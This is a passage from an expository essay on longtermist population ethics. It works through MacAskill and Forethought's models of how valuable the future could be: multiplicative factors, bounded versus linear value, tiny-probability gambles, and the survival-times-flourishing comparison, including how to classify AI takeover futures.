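These figures are close to MacAskill's estimate. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* reports that he once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be, and has since settled on 5–10%. But he reached that range by other arguments, and the choice of five factors is arbitrary. The average future would score 0.14 with three factors and 0.009 with ten. The uniform draws are also arbitrary, and they suit a world in which nobody is trying very hard to find and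 fix mistakes.

### Changing the assumptions

The model's results depend heavily on its assumptions. The next table shows the results when one assumption changes at a time, with five factors throughout and the 99.99th percentile set to 1.

| Version of the model | Average score | Share of futures that are mostly great (above 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent factors, multiplied | 0.05 | 0.6% |
| All factors rise and fall together | 0.17 | 13% |
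| Geometric mean of the factors | 0.44 | 35% |
| Ordinary average of the factors | 0.55 | 62% |
| One factor runs from −1 to 1 | 0 | 0.4% |

The five factors are unlikely to be independent. A society that reasons well about digital minds will probably also reason well about wellbeing, and a vicious dictator could get everything wrong at once. As MacAskill points out, correlation can greatly raise the average without improving any single factor. It does this by making complete successes more common. If all five factors always take the same value, the average future is more than three times as good as it is when they are independent, but the typical future is still poor, with a median of only 0.03.

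MacAskill also concludes that a single decision-maker might be better than many, even one who did somewhat worse on each factor. If a single decision-maker scored 10% lower on all five factors, but the factors moved together, the average product would be 0.9<sup>5</sup>/6, or about 0.10, compared with 0.03 for independent factors. He doesn't recommend one-person rule, and warns that people who seek power for good ends should doubt both their own virtue and their ability to recognize it in others.

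Compensation makes a much larger difference. If success on one factor can fully make up for failure on another, value is more like an average than a product, and most futures are mostly great. If value is instead the geometric mean of the factors, which for five factors is the fifth root of their product, every factor is still essential because a zero on any of them makes the whole future worthless. Yet the average score rises from 0.05 to 0.44. Forethought's pessimistic result therefore depends not only on every factor being essential but also on value falling steeply as soon as any factor falls short, and nobody has measured how steeply it does.

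Forethought's examples don't settle which formula is right. As Forethought says, someone with a good career, loving friends and severe depression may well have a life closer to the average than to the best, but that could be true on either formula. Animal farming is a case of subtraction, not multiplication, because the animals' suffering subtracts from the good in human lives, and the total could be high again if people's lives improved enough.

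Another assumption in the model is that one set of choices governs the whole civilization. If billions of galaxies were instead governed separately, some would do badly and others very well, and on a linear view the successes would partly make up for the failures. The average would still be about 3% of the maximum, but the total would hardly vary between futures. Even the 99.99th percentile would then be about 3%, so nearly every future would score close to 1 while wasting about 97% of what was physically possible. On this scale, a future that went very badly can still score highly if it went about as well as it realistically could.

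The outlook is worse if factors can be negative. When every factor is between 0 and 1, no future can be worse than extinction, but a future in which a civilization tortured its digital minds surely could be. Multiplying the factors works badly if several can be negative, because two moral disasters would then count as a success. If only one factor can be negative and it is as likely to be bad as good, the average value of the future is zero and half of all futures are worse than extinction. If that factor runs from −0.5 to 1, the average is about half what it was in the original model. In these cases, doing well on the other factors can do harm, because a cruel civilization causes more suffering the further it spreads.

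In a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, Carl Shulman accepts the model for the sake of argument and says that if the future depends on a great many factors, many will still go wrong whichever ones we fix. Multiplying the future's value by ten might only raise it from 10<sup>−10</sup> to 10<sup>−9</sup> of the best future's value. He would rather protect the worlds in which wealth, better reasoning and bargaining tend to get all the factors right together, for instance by preventing a permanent dictatorship governed by whim.

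MacAskill replies that this depends on the number of factors. He agrees if there are a hundred, but says that if there are five, ensuring that one goes perfectly doubles the average score from 0.05 to 0.10. In the model, that is as great a gain as preventing certain extinction. He adds that people could concentrate on worlds where all but one factor has already gone right, or improve all the factors together. Shulman's point still limits the argument from fragility, because a more fragile future leaves more value to gain in principle but less to gain by fixing any one factor.

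### How much better the best uses are

Forethought's case for misuse also rests on the premise that the best uses of a resource are worth far more than ordinary good ones. Its evidence is that a few cases far exceed the rest in wealth, city size and the benefits of health programmes, and that the same seems true of some human experiences. In one survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second. Intensity is only a rough guide to value, though, and a survey of human memories is weak evidence about minds that nobody has built. Forethought adds that even someone unsure about the gap should expect it to be large on average, but this depends on the units. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the best use is 1,000 times as good as an ordinary one, and otherwise they are equal. Measured in ordinary lives, the best use is worth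 about 101 on average, which makes an ordinary use look nearly worthless. But if we score the ordinary use as a fraction of the best one in each case and then average, it gets 0.90. Without the premise that the best uses are far better, a civilization that filled the galaxies with free and happy people might do very well. If ordinary good lives were 60% as valuable as the best use of the same resources, that future would score about 0.6 on a linear view and count as mostly great, while at 1% it would score 0.01. Common-sense utopia would still be a severe loss on a linear view because it would be too small, but building more of it might be enough to fix that.

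## Whether more resources always mean more value

Common-sense utopia, a happy society that never leaves the solar system, is a severe loss only if value keeps rising as a civilization uses more resources. On a bounded view, total value has an upper limit, and if that limit is low, a good society in one star system may already be close to it. Whether value is linear or bounded in resources changes which loss is largest: misuse, delayed expansion, or extinction.

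Let *x* be the number of star systems that a civilization uses well. A simple curve with a low ceiling is

$$v(x)=\frac{x}{x+\tfrac14}.$$

The bounded view gives one star system a value of 0.8, the score that common-sense utopia gets on Forethought's bounded views, and rises slowly towards 1 as the number of star systems grows. The table compares it with a linear view, on the assumption that a best feasible future uses all of the roughly 10<sup>22</sup> stars within reach.

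| Loss | Linear view | Low ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a million years late, then using everything well | 0.0002 | 5 × 10<sup>−27</sup> |
| Common-sense utopia instead of a best feasible future | Nearly 1 | 0.2 |
| Extinction instead of common-sense utopia | 10<sup>−22</sup> | 0.8 |
| Extinction instead of a best feasible future | 1 | 1 |

On the linear view, staying small is almost exactly as bad as dying out. With the low ceiling, extinction is a much larger loss than staying small, and losing distant galaxies hardly matters. Even a civilization that waited 150 billion years, until only our own group of galaxies remained within reach, would lose less than one part in a trillion of the possible value. It would still have a reason to hurry if people were dying or in danger in the meantime.

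Some views fall between bounded and linear ones. If value grew with the logarithm of resources, it would have no ceiling, but a civilization that filled one galaxy of 10<sup>11</sup> stars would score about 0.5, and common-sense utopia about 0.01. Forethought sets such views aside because it thinks they share nearly all the problems of both. It also sets aside views on which value grows faster than resources, because these would justify a high risk of extinction for a chance of settling space slightly sooner.

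### A one in 100,000 chance of the best

Linear views imply that a tiny chance of a near-best future can be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia, which many people find impossible to accept. For example, a gamble might offer a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction. A near-best future is worth at least 0.9, so on a linear view the gamble is worth at least 9 × 10<sup>−6</sup>. That is about 90 quadrillion times the value of a utopia that uses one star in 10<sup>22</sup>. The gamble would still be better if its chance of success were ten quadrillion times smaller.

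Someone can hold a linear view and still refuse to gamble. As Forethought points out, a view about which prospects are better doesn't settle what anyone may do, and it may be wrong to take huge risks on other people's behalf. But this still leaves the uncomfortable implication that we should hope the gamble happens. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, suggests a different rule of choice, stochastic dominance. One option beats another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. He argues that with enough background uncertainty, this rule keeps most of the sensible advice of expected value and avoids most of its extreme gambles. If we set background uncertainty aside, neither option here dominates, because the utopia is far more likely to achieve something, but only the gamble could achieve a great deal.

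The other response is to give up linearity, which also has a drawback. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. A devil offers ten times as many years if the person accepts a 0.1% cut in the chance that the ticket works, and then repeats the offer. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the ticket is good for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years and has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working.

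Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of uncertain prospects must do one of three things:

- favour an arbitrarily small chance of a big enough prize over any certain good, which they call recklessness;
- allow someone to refuse an arbitrarily large gain in order to avoid a tiny extra risk, which they call timidity;
- deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

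Combining expected value with a linear view is reckless, while combining it with a bounded view is timid, which can look just as strange. Suppose ten billion happy years come close to the upper limit on value. One coin toss offers ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another offers 10<sup>80</sup> happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. On the bounded view, the first toss can be better, because the extra second of misery matters more than the extra happy years. Under weak assumptions, recklessness leads to preferring any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any finite good for certain. The 0.001% gamble is therefore a real objection to linear views, but rejecting the gamble commits people to hard conclusions elsewhere.

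### A ceiling on the whole universe

MacAskill and Moorhouse have a more direct reply. They argue that most bounded views are demanding too, so that a ceiling rarely makes a mostly-great future easy to reach. (Their word for demanding views is "fussy", and for tolerant ones "easygoing".)

The most natural ceiling applies to the value of the universe as a whole. On leading cosmological theories, the universe is far larger than the part we can observe, and may be infinite. Other civilizations then very probably exist beyond our reach, and everything humanity could do would add only a little to the total. A short enough piece of a smooth curve is almost straight. If *B* is the amount of good that exists anyway and *x* is what we add, then

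$$V(B+x)-V(B)\approx V'(B)\,x,$$

which is linear in *x*.

Suppose the value of *x* units of good is *V*(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1/9), where one unit is the most good that humanity could create. If we are alone, using half of our resources achieves 91% of the value that using all of them would. If others have created nine times as much good as we ever could, using half achieves 53%. If they have created a million times as much, it achieves 50%, as on a linear view.

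Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove similar results for many views on which value is not a simple sum. Suppose only average wellbeing matters and 10 billion people each have a wellbeing of 1. Raising them all to 2 gives a better average than adding 100 billion new people at 1.5. But if there are also 10 trillion beings with a wellbeing of 0, whom neither option affects, the improvement brings the overall average to 0.002 while the new people bring it to 0.016, so adding people is better.

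In a large enough world, the average view behaves like a critical-level view whose threshold is the average wellbeing of everyone unaffected. The number of people then matters a great deal, but adding more is not always better. If the 10 trillion unaffected beings had a wellbeing of 1.6, adding people at 1.5 would make things worse. How large the unaffected population must be depends on the choice. Earth's animals outnumber its people many times over, which may be enough for decisions about the present population. A choice about 10<sup>22</sup> star systems would require a vast number of unaffected beings elsewhere.

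The argument about smooth curves has a gap, though. Our contribution has to be small compared with the scale on which the curve bends, and a large background doesn't guarantee that. Consider a ceiling of the form *V*(*x*) = 1 − *e*<sup>−*x*/*k*</sup>. Then

$$V(B+x)-V(B)=e^{-B/k}\left(1-e^{-x/k}\right).$$

The background multiplies the value of every option by the same factor, so it doesn't affect how they compare. If *k* is small enough that one star system achieves 80% of what humanity could achieve, it does so however many aliens there are. So a ceiling on the value of the whole universe can still be tolerant.

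The problem arises when nobody knows how much exists elsewhere. With that value of *k*, each additional utopia elsewhere makes our own choices matter five times less, so a one in a million chance that we are alone would count for more than near-certainty that ten other utopias exist. Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar problem for bounded views in general. In a society whose history was almost certainly wonderful, an action that helps a few people only if a conspiracy theory about a terrible past is true might be better than one that helps everyone if the theory is false. The mathematics of small changes is beyond dispute, but a universal ceiling is linear in practice only if the population elsewhere is also large and the curve bends slowly enough.

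### A ceiling on what humanity adds

People who find common-sense utopia nearly ideal probably aren't thinking about aliens. Their view may apply the upper limit on value only to the difference humanity makes, regardless of what exists elsewhere. On such a view, an option can count as better even though it gives the universe as a whole worse prospects.

Suppose that the rest of the universe contains either 0 or 4 units of good, with equal probability. One plan adds 5 units either way, for a total of 5 or 9. Another adds 10 units if the rest is empty and 2 if it isn't, for a total of 10 or 6. The second plan is better for the universe, since an even chance of 6 or 10 beats an even chance of 5 or 9. But if we value adding *x* units at *x*/(*x* + 1), the first plan scores 0.83 on average and the second only 0.79. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) shows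 that a natural way of combining risk aversion with a concern for one's own difference violates stochastic dominance in this way. When everyone in a group reasons like this, their combined result can also be worse.

Forethought considers this a major problem for such views. It then argues that even someone who accepts the problem has to decide how to combine good and bad things. Let *g* be the amount of good in a future and *b* the amount of bad, measured so that one unit of each cancels out at small scales. Let *v*<sub>b</sub> be a function that is zero at zero and has a ceiling. The two methods are

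$$V_{\text{separate}}=v_b(g)+v_b(-b),\qquad V_{\text{joint}}=v_b(g-b).$$

Separate totalling applies the curve to the goods and the bads separately, then adds the results. Joint totalling subtracts the bads from the goods, then applies the curve. The table uses the low-ceiling curve from above, with a matching floor for bad things, so that *v*<sub>b</sub>(*x*) = *x*/(|*x*| + 1/4). Each unit is one star system's worth.

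| Goods | Bads | Separate | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,001 | 0.00 | −0.80 |
| 1,000,001 | 1,000,000 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

Five good systems and no bad ones are far better than ten good systems and one bad one if goods and bads are totalled separately, but slightly worse if they are totalled together.

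The third row gives Forethought's main argument against seeing separate totalling as a tolerant view. If one good star system is enough to get more than halfway to the ceiling, one bad star system is enough to get more than halfway to the floor. A civilization that fills every star system within reach therefore fails to be mostly great if one part in 10<sup>22</sup> goes wrong. If the worst futures are worse than the best ones are good, as seems plausible, an even smaller part is enough.

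The arithmetic in this step is sound, but the fraction obscures the amount of suffering. One star system's worth of bads is as terrible as common-sense utopia is wonderful, and might mean a hundred billion people in agony. It isn't absurd to think that this would spoil a future, however many galaxies full of happy people that future also contained.

Separate totalling also sets a demanding standard mainly for large civilizations. If one part in a million of common-sense utopia is bad, it still scores 0.8, because a millionth of a star system is very little in absolute terms. If the same society spreads to 10<sup>22</sup> stars with the same proportion of bads, the value of the goods approaches 1, the value of the bads approaches −1, and the score falls to about zero. On this view, leaving most resources idle loses little value, while careless expansion could lose a great deal. A mostly-great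 future is then a narrow target only if civilization is likely to expand.

The floor creates a different problem. In a world that contains a million star systems of suffering and nothing good, adding any amount of further suffering can lower the score by at most 0.00000025, while adding 100,000 happy people raises it by 0.000004. Creating those people along with a trillion more star systems of suffering would therefore be an improvement. Forethought thinks this is totally wrong, and few people would disagree. Removing the floor avoids this result, but then a large civilization with a tiny proportion of bads can easily be worse than extinction.

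Under joint totalling, the tolerant option, a future in which a tenth of the galaxies are terrible still scores close to 1, because the good ones far outnumber them. But the last two rows of the table show what Forethought calls "scale tipping", in which changing one star system out of about two million from bad to good takes the future from far worse than extinction to mostly great. Without a floor, joint totalling also tends to favour extinction. If the worst future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good, a roughly one-in-10,000 chance of the worst cancels out a near-certainty of the best.

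### What a defender of a tolerant view can say

Scale tipping and the bias towards extinction are consequences that Forethought expects us to reject, just as defenders of bounded views expect us to reject the 0.001% gamble, but neither is a contradiction. A defender might add that our intuitions about a million terrible galaxies balanced by a million good ones are weak, while our preference for a guaranteed paradise is strong. Tolerant views may be a small share of the possible bounded views, but that alone is little evidence about how likely they are to be true, because describing more variations on a view's rivals doesn't make the view less plausible.

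In a comment on the summary by MacAskill and Moorhouse, a reader proposes a tolerant view that avoids scale tipping. It multiplies average wellbeing by a function of population that levels off. If nine tenths of a huge population have lives worth 1 and a tenth have lives worth −1, the average is 0.8, and the future can score close to 0.8. If goods and bads almost balance, the average is close to zero, and one more happy star system hardly changes it. MacAskill identifies this as a version of Ng's variable-value view and agrees that it solves the tipping problem. He still objects that the ceiling must apply to humanity's own contribution, that people unaffected by a choice can change which option is best, and that near-term extinction would probably come out as very good. The last objection depends on the reader's choice to let bad worlds get worse without limit.

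A ceiling also seems less arbitrary if there is a reason for it. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill based on work with Tarsney, finds one in variety. On this view, each kind of good experience has value, but close copies add less and less. In a toy version with nine kinds, any number of copies of a single experience scores less than 6, while a varied population can approach 9. Because the total has a maximum, a certain good *B* beats a gamble that otherwise yields nothing whenever the chance of winning is below

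$$\frac{V(B)}{V_{\max}}.$$

So this view rejects any gamble at long enough odds, but it may still accept the one at 0.001%. MacAskill suspects that approaching the maximum would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. If common-sense utopia achieved only a billionth of the maximum, a 0.001% chance of getting close to the maximum would still be better. In his replies to comments on *The Saturation View*, MacAskill says that even a future full of joyful and very different lives might achieve only a small fraction of what was possible, for instance if all of them were recognizably human.

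The saturation view totals goods and bads separately, and MacAskill regards its treatment of very bad worlds as the strongest argument against it. If the total badness of suffering is also limited, adding more of the same suffering eventually makes a world almost no worse. One commenter adds that an infinite, varied universe would already contain unlimited amounts of every kind of experience, so nothing we did could improve it. The draft's preferred answer is that further copies of an experience add infinitesimal amounts of value, enough to break ties between our options.

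### Not knowing which view is right

Someone unsure whether value has a ceiling might want to average the different views. Forethought gives an example of three views, each with a one-third chance of being correct.

| Future | No bounds | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

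The average score of common-sense utopia is

$$\frac{0.0001+0.8+0.8}{3}\approx 0.533.$$

A guaranteed utopia would then be better than a coin flip between a best feasible future and extinction, but slightly worse than the same gamble with a 54% chance of success. This compromise assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. The gap has a size of 1 on each view only because extinction is labelled 0 and the best feasible future 1 for convenience. MacAskill says in the comments on the summary that treating this gap as a common unit would be a big mistake.

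Forethought uses a choice between two policies to show how much depends on this. The safer policy has a 5% chance of a near-best future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The bolder one has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The next table gives each policy's average score under each of the three views above, counting a near-best future as the best feasible one and dystopia as the worst. Each row uses different units, so scores are comparable only within a row.

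| Gap that matters equally on every view | Safer policy | Bolder policy |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | 0.53 | −333 |
| Worst to best | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Worst to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Different gaps for different pairs of views | 170 | 1,700 |

Under the first method, the bolder policy is hundreds of times as bad as getting extinction instead of the best future. The other three methods favour the bolder policy. Forethought also equalizes the spread of each view's scores across a fixed range of possible outcomes, which leaves the policies nearly tied, with the safer one slightly ahead.

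It objects that the first three methods depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On a linear view, that made the best possible future over a billion times better. If the best future must always count as 1, the same discovery makes any good of fixed size, such as a thousand happy lives, count for less than a billionth as much as before. It would be absurd to give a linear view almost no weight in decisions about those lives because of a discovery about distant galaxies.

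The last method compares the views in pairs. On both the unbounded view and the view with only a ceiling, the badness of suffering grows in proportion to its amount, so the two plausibly agree about how bad the worst future is. The two views with a ceiling agree about every good future. Together, these comparisons imply that the best future is worth 10,000 times as much on the unbounded view as on the other two. Forethought cautiously concludes that the unbounded view should usually have the most influence in choices between options better than extinction.

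But that brings back the gamble that made bounded views attractive. Beckstead and Thomas argue that anyone who weighs moral theories by expected value, and gives any credence to a reckless one, must act recklessly too. Suppose that someone is almost certain that value has a low ceiling, gives a linear view one chance in a billion, and compares the two in pairs. If common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 on both views, a best feasible future is worth about 8 × 10<sup>21</sup> on the linear view. The 0.001% gamble is then worth about 70 million, even after multiplying by the one-in-a-billion credence, while the guaranteed utopia is worth 0.8.

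Forethought mentions one way to resist this. If supporters of an unbounded view had to choose where to use their influence before learning what the universe was like, they would save it for possible worlds with far more to gain than ours, perhaps infinitely more, and so would have little say in ours. Someone who rejects both that bargain and the gamble has to weigh moral views by something other than expected value.

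## Putting the three losses on one scale

MacAskill and Trammell compare extinction with misuse in a model with two numbers, and delay can be added as a third. Surviving (*S*) is the probability that nothing this century fixes the future at near-zero value. Flourishing (*F*) is the expected value of the future given survival, as a share of the value of a best feasible future. The expected value of the future is roughly *S* × *F*.

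### Why the two numbers multiply

Let *V* be the value of everything after 2100, counting only the difference that life from Earth makes to the universe. Civilization either survives this century or it doesn't, so

$$E[V]=S\,E[V\mid\text{survival}]+(1-S)\,E[V\mid\text{catastrophe}].$$

By definition, a catastrophe leaves the future's value within 0.1 percentage points of zero, so the second term nearly vanishes. A civilization that survives this century could still meet a catastrophe in a later one. Let *L* be the probability that it avoids one for a very long time, such as the next billion years. If futures that end sooner are worth little by comparison, then

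$$E[V]\approx S\times L\times F.$$

MacAskill and Trammell assume that nothing we do now affects *L*, so they drop it, leaving *S* × *F*. If *L* were 0.5, every gain calculated below would be half as large, but the ratios between them would be the same.

They admit that holding *L* fixed isn't strictly realistic. They think their case would be stronger without this assumption, because work that makes later centuries safer is probably more like improving a society than stopping one disaster. The model also assumes that value adds up across time and that *F* is positive, since otherwise survival would do harm. Because the model starts in 2100, it leaves out the deaths of people alive today, which are a strong reason to prevent extinction whatever *F* is.

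### Where the factor of 36 comes from

If *S* is 0.8 and *F* is 0.1, which is close to what MacAskill believes, the future is worth 0.08. Removing all the risk would raise its value to 0.10, a gain of 2% of the value of a best feasible future. Making every surviving future a best feasible one, with the risk unchanged, would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 72%, or 36 times as much. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) adds that raising *F* from 0.10 to 0.125 would do as much good as removing all the risk, since 0.8 × 0.125 is also 0.10.

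The ratio between the two gains is

$$\frac{S(1-F)}{F(1-S)}=\frac{S/(1-S)}{F/(1-F)}.$$

This is the odds of survival divided by *F*/(1 − *F*). In the example, the odds of survival are 4 to 1 and *F*/(1 − *F*) is 1/9, which gives 36. The table shows this case and the range that MacAskill and Trammell consider reasonable.

| *S* | *F* | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from perfecting *F* | Ratio | Ratio for one percentage point of each |
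|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.720 | 36 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.903 | 361 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 9,801 | 99 |

The ratio grows so quickly because optimism about survival and pessimism about quality both push it up. When survival is nearly certain, little risk is left to remove, and a poor expected future makes removing it less valuable. Perfecting *F* gains more than perfecting *S* whenever *S* is larger than *F*. The ratio is about 0.5 for someone who gives civilization a 5% chance of surviving and expects an average future worth 0.1 if it does. It is also about 0.5 for someone who accepts MacAskill's 80% chance of survival but holds a bounded view on which most surviving societies come close to the ceiling, so that *F* is about 0.9.

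Given their uncertainty, MacAskill and Trammell put the ratio at around 100. That seems high if the first row of the table is a serious possibility. If we give equal weight to the three rows that make up their range, leaving out the main example, the average gain is 0.059 from removing all risk and 0.74 from perfecting *F*. The ratio is then only about 12, and almost all of the gain from removing risk comes from the first row. To reach 100, we would have to give that row no more than about a 5% chance. Survival matters most when *F* is fairly high, so even a modest chance of such a case lowers the overall ratio a lot.

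The two gains also don't add up to the whole shortfall. Raising both *S* and *F* to 1 would add 0.92 to the present 0.08, but the separate gains of 0.02 and 0.72 come to only 0.74. The other 0.18 requires solving both problems. Making the future much better would also make survival much more valuable, because once *F* is 1, removing the same 20% risk gains 0.20 instead of 0.02.

### Converting risk and quality into years of delay

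Because *S* and *F* multiply, improvements to them should be compared by percentage change. Ord reaches the same conclusion in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, where he plots the value humanity achieves at each moment and takes the area under the curve as the value of the future. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% multiplies the expected area by 81/80, or 1.0125. A permanent improvement in quality also multiplies the whole area, so the option with the larger factor is better. Raising *F* from 0.10 to 0.11 multiplies the area by 1.1, and this 10% gain is eight times the 1.25% gain from the higher chance of survival.

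Delay can go into the same product. The following formula is an extension of MacAskill and Trammell's model and doesn't appear in their work or in Ord's. It uses Ord's estimate that cosmic expansion takes about one part in 5 billion of the reachable resources each year. If expansion starts *T* years late,

$$E[V]\approx S\times F\times\left(1-\frac{T}{5\times10^{9}}\right).$$

A small gain in *S* then makes up for a delay of about

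$$T\approx 5\times10^{9}\times\frac{\Delta S}{S}\ \text{years},$$

and the same formula works for *F*. With *S* at 0.8, one percentage point of survival is worth about 62.5 million years of delay. With *F* at 0.1, one percentage point of quality is worth about 500 million. These are slight overestimates, because a late start also loses part of the improvement. The table allows for that. Its last column uses a different cost of delay, a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a catastrophe while people wait.

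| Improvement, starting from *S* = 0.8 and *F* = 0.1 | Gain in value | Delay that cancels it, cosmic rate only | Delay that cancels it, with yearly danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One percentage point of *S* | 0.001 | 62 million years | 124 years |
| One percentage point of *F* | 0.008 | 455 million years | 953 years |
| *F* rises to 0.125 | 0.02 | 1 billion years | 2,200 years |
| *F* rises to 1 | 0.72 | Over 10 billion years | 23,000 years |

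The bottom entry for the cosmic rate comes from Ord's figures for long delays, because losses slow after the first billion years and the straight-line formula no longer works.

The conversion also depends on how long the future could be. If humanity could last only a million years and the end date were fixed, as in one of Ord's examples, a year's delay would lose about a millionth of the value. One percentage point of survival would then be worth about 12,500 years of delay, and one point of quality about 100,000 years. If value has a low upper limit, losing distant galaxies loses almost no value, so the cosmic rate would justify far longer delays than those in the table.

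At the cosmic rate, a ten-year pause does as much harm as lowering *S* by less than 0.2 millionths of a percentage point. The effects on *S* and *F* will therefore decide whether any realistic pause does good or harm overall. Suppose a pause raises *S* from 0.80 to 0.81 but leaves worse people in charge. It does harm overall if *F* falls from 0.10 to below about 0.0988, and nobody can estimate *F* nearly precisely enough to detect such a small change.

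Forethought has a starker example of a choice that changes both numbers. Small terrorist groups have gained the means to kill everyone, which creates a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable for ever. Write *P* for the probability of avoiding catastrophe and *K* for the expected value if we do, with *b* marking what happens if we do nothing useful and *x* marking what happens if we act. The change in value is

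$$\Delta E[V]=(P_x-P_b)K_b+P_x(K_x-K_b).$$

Here that comes to 0.01*K*<sub>b</sub> − 0.05*K*<sub>b</sub>, a loss of 4% of *K*<sub>b</sub>. Maxipok still favors the world government because it includes only the first term. If the risk of extinction were 20%, the same government would be well worth having, since it would raise the expected value from 0.80*K*<sub>b</sub> to 0.95*K*<sub>b</sub>. *K*<sub>b</sub> multiplies every term in both cases, so people who disagree about whether the future is worth 0.1 or 0.9 should still agree about what to do.

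### Which futures a rescue saves

Multiplying *S* by *F* assumes that every rescued future is of average value. In MacAskill and Trammell's two-world example, the well-run world has a 2% risk and a future worth 0.19, while the badly run world has a 38% risk and a future worth 0.01. A rescued future is therefore worth 0.019 on average instead of 0.10, so a percentage point of *S* is worth about a fifth of what it first appeared to be.

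The effect on the overall comparison is just as large. Removing all the risk in both worlds gains 0.0038 instead of 0.02, while perfecting the surviving futures gains 0.70, so the ratio of the second gain to the first rises from 36 to about 185. The example also changes *F*. Well-run worlds are more likely to survive, so the average future is worth 0.12 given survival, while 0.10 is the average before conditioning on survival.

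MacAskill and Trammell see no strong reason for a matching discount on work to improve *F*, and their example supports this view. Both worlds in it fall far short of the best, by 0.81 and 0.99. If we weight each world by its shortfall, the average chance of survival is 78%, only slightly below the original 80%.

The discount might be larger than five-fold. Worlds close to catastrophe may also be more prone to threats and cruelty, and MacAskill and Trammell think that, on some moral views, the average rescued future could plausibly even be worse than extinction. A rescued world is also more likely to face high danger every year, so it may not last long after the rescue.

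But MacAskill and Trammell get the factor of five by assuming two extremely different worlds. One is 19 times as dangerous as the other, and its future is worth a nineteenth as much. Suppose the risks were instead 15% and 25%, and the futures worth 0.15 and 0.05. The averages would still be 20% and 0.10, but a rescued future would be worth 0.0875 on average, only an eighth less than the average future. The discount also depends on the cause of the danger. An asteroid is as likely to be heading for a well-run world as for a badly run one, so finding it early may save a fairly typical future, whereas preventing a war between reckless governments probably doesn't.

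In MacAskill and Trammell's counterexample, better algorithms make AI both more dangerous and more useful, so catastrophe is instead more likely where the future is worth more. In an invented example with two equally likely cases, the risk is 30% and the future is worth 0.15 if algorithms can improve greatly, and the risk is 10% and the future is worth 0.05 if they can't. Three quarters of catastrophes would then happen in the first case, and a future saved from catastrophe would be worth 0.125 on average, compared with 0.10 across both cases.

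Competition might have a similar effect, since rivalry between companies or countries can both make a technology more dangerous and produce many of the discoveries that make life better. A discount still seems more likely than a premium for disasters caused by incompetence or hostility, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as exact as a factor of five.

### What a percentage point costs

The ratio of 36 compares how much value is missing, not how much a given effort would gain. Nobody can recover the whole 72%, since reaching *F* = 1 would mean that the average surviving future was as good as one that now lies at the 99.99th percentile. If people could realistically raise *F* only to 0.3, the gain would be 0.16, or eight times the gain from removing all the risk. If they could raise it only to 0.2, the gain would be four times that from removing all the risk. The comparison with *F*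 = 0.125 is more useful because it doesn't require a perfect future, although it still assumes perfect safety, which is hardly realistic either.

For smaller improvements, the answer depends on whether we compare equal gains in percentage points or equal proportional reductions in each problem. Raising *F* by one percentage point is worth eight times as much as raising *S* by one. Cutting the shortfall in *F* by 1% is worth 36 times as much as cutting the risk by 1%, because the shortfall is 90 percentage points and the risk is 20. MacAskill and Trammell prefer the second comparison, which is natural if a given effort removes the same fraction of either problem. It would be misleading if each percentage point took the same effort.

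A point of *F* may also take more effort to gain than a point of *S*. With the main example's numbers, work on survival does more good per unit of effort if a point of *F* takes more than eight times as much effort as a point of *S*. With the full selection discount from the two-world example, the threshold rises to about 42 times.

MacAskill and Trammell guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival and 10 to 100 times less tractable, and treat these differences as roughly cancelling out. Combining the extremes of those guesses with the extremes of their table, work on flourishing could be anywhere from a fifth as valuable as work on survival to nearly 100,000 times as valuable. They are right to conclude only that the two are at least in the same ballpark, which is much more cautious than the ratio of 100 would suggest.

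### Where near zero ends

The line between failing to survive and failing to flourish is partly a matter of choice. If only futures with a value of exactly zero counted as failing to survive, nearly all current work on AI takeover would count as work on flourishing, because a world run by AI would very probably have some value. To avoid this, MacAskill and Trammell also count futures with values close to zero as failing to survive.

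MacAskill and Trammell admit this has odd results, since some AI takeovers and human coups affect *S* while others affect *F*. Futures of astronomical suffering also count as survival, because their value is far from zero. They considered dividing futures by whether humans are in control, but found that distinction even less clear. They also think a future outside human control could have considerable value, and that some people should work to improve it.

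Aliens cause a further difficulty, because a textbook AI takeover that kept galaxies from them would be clearly worse than extinction and so would count as survival. MacAskill and Trammell avoid this by giving such a takeover a value of zero and measuring other futures against it.

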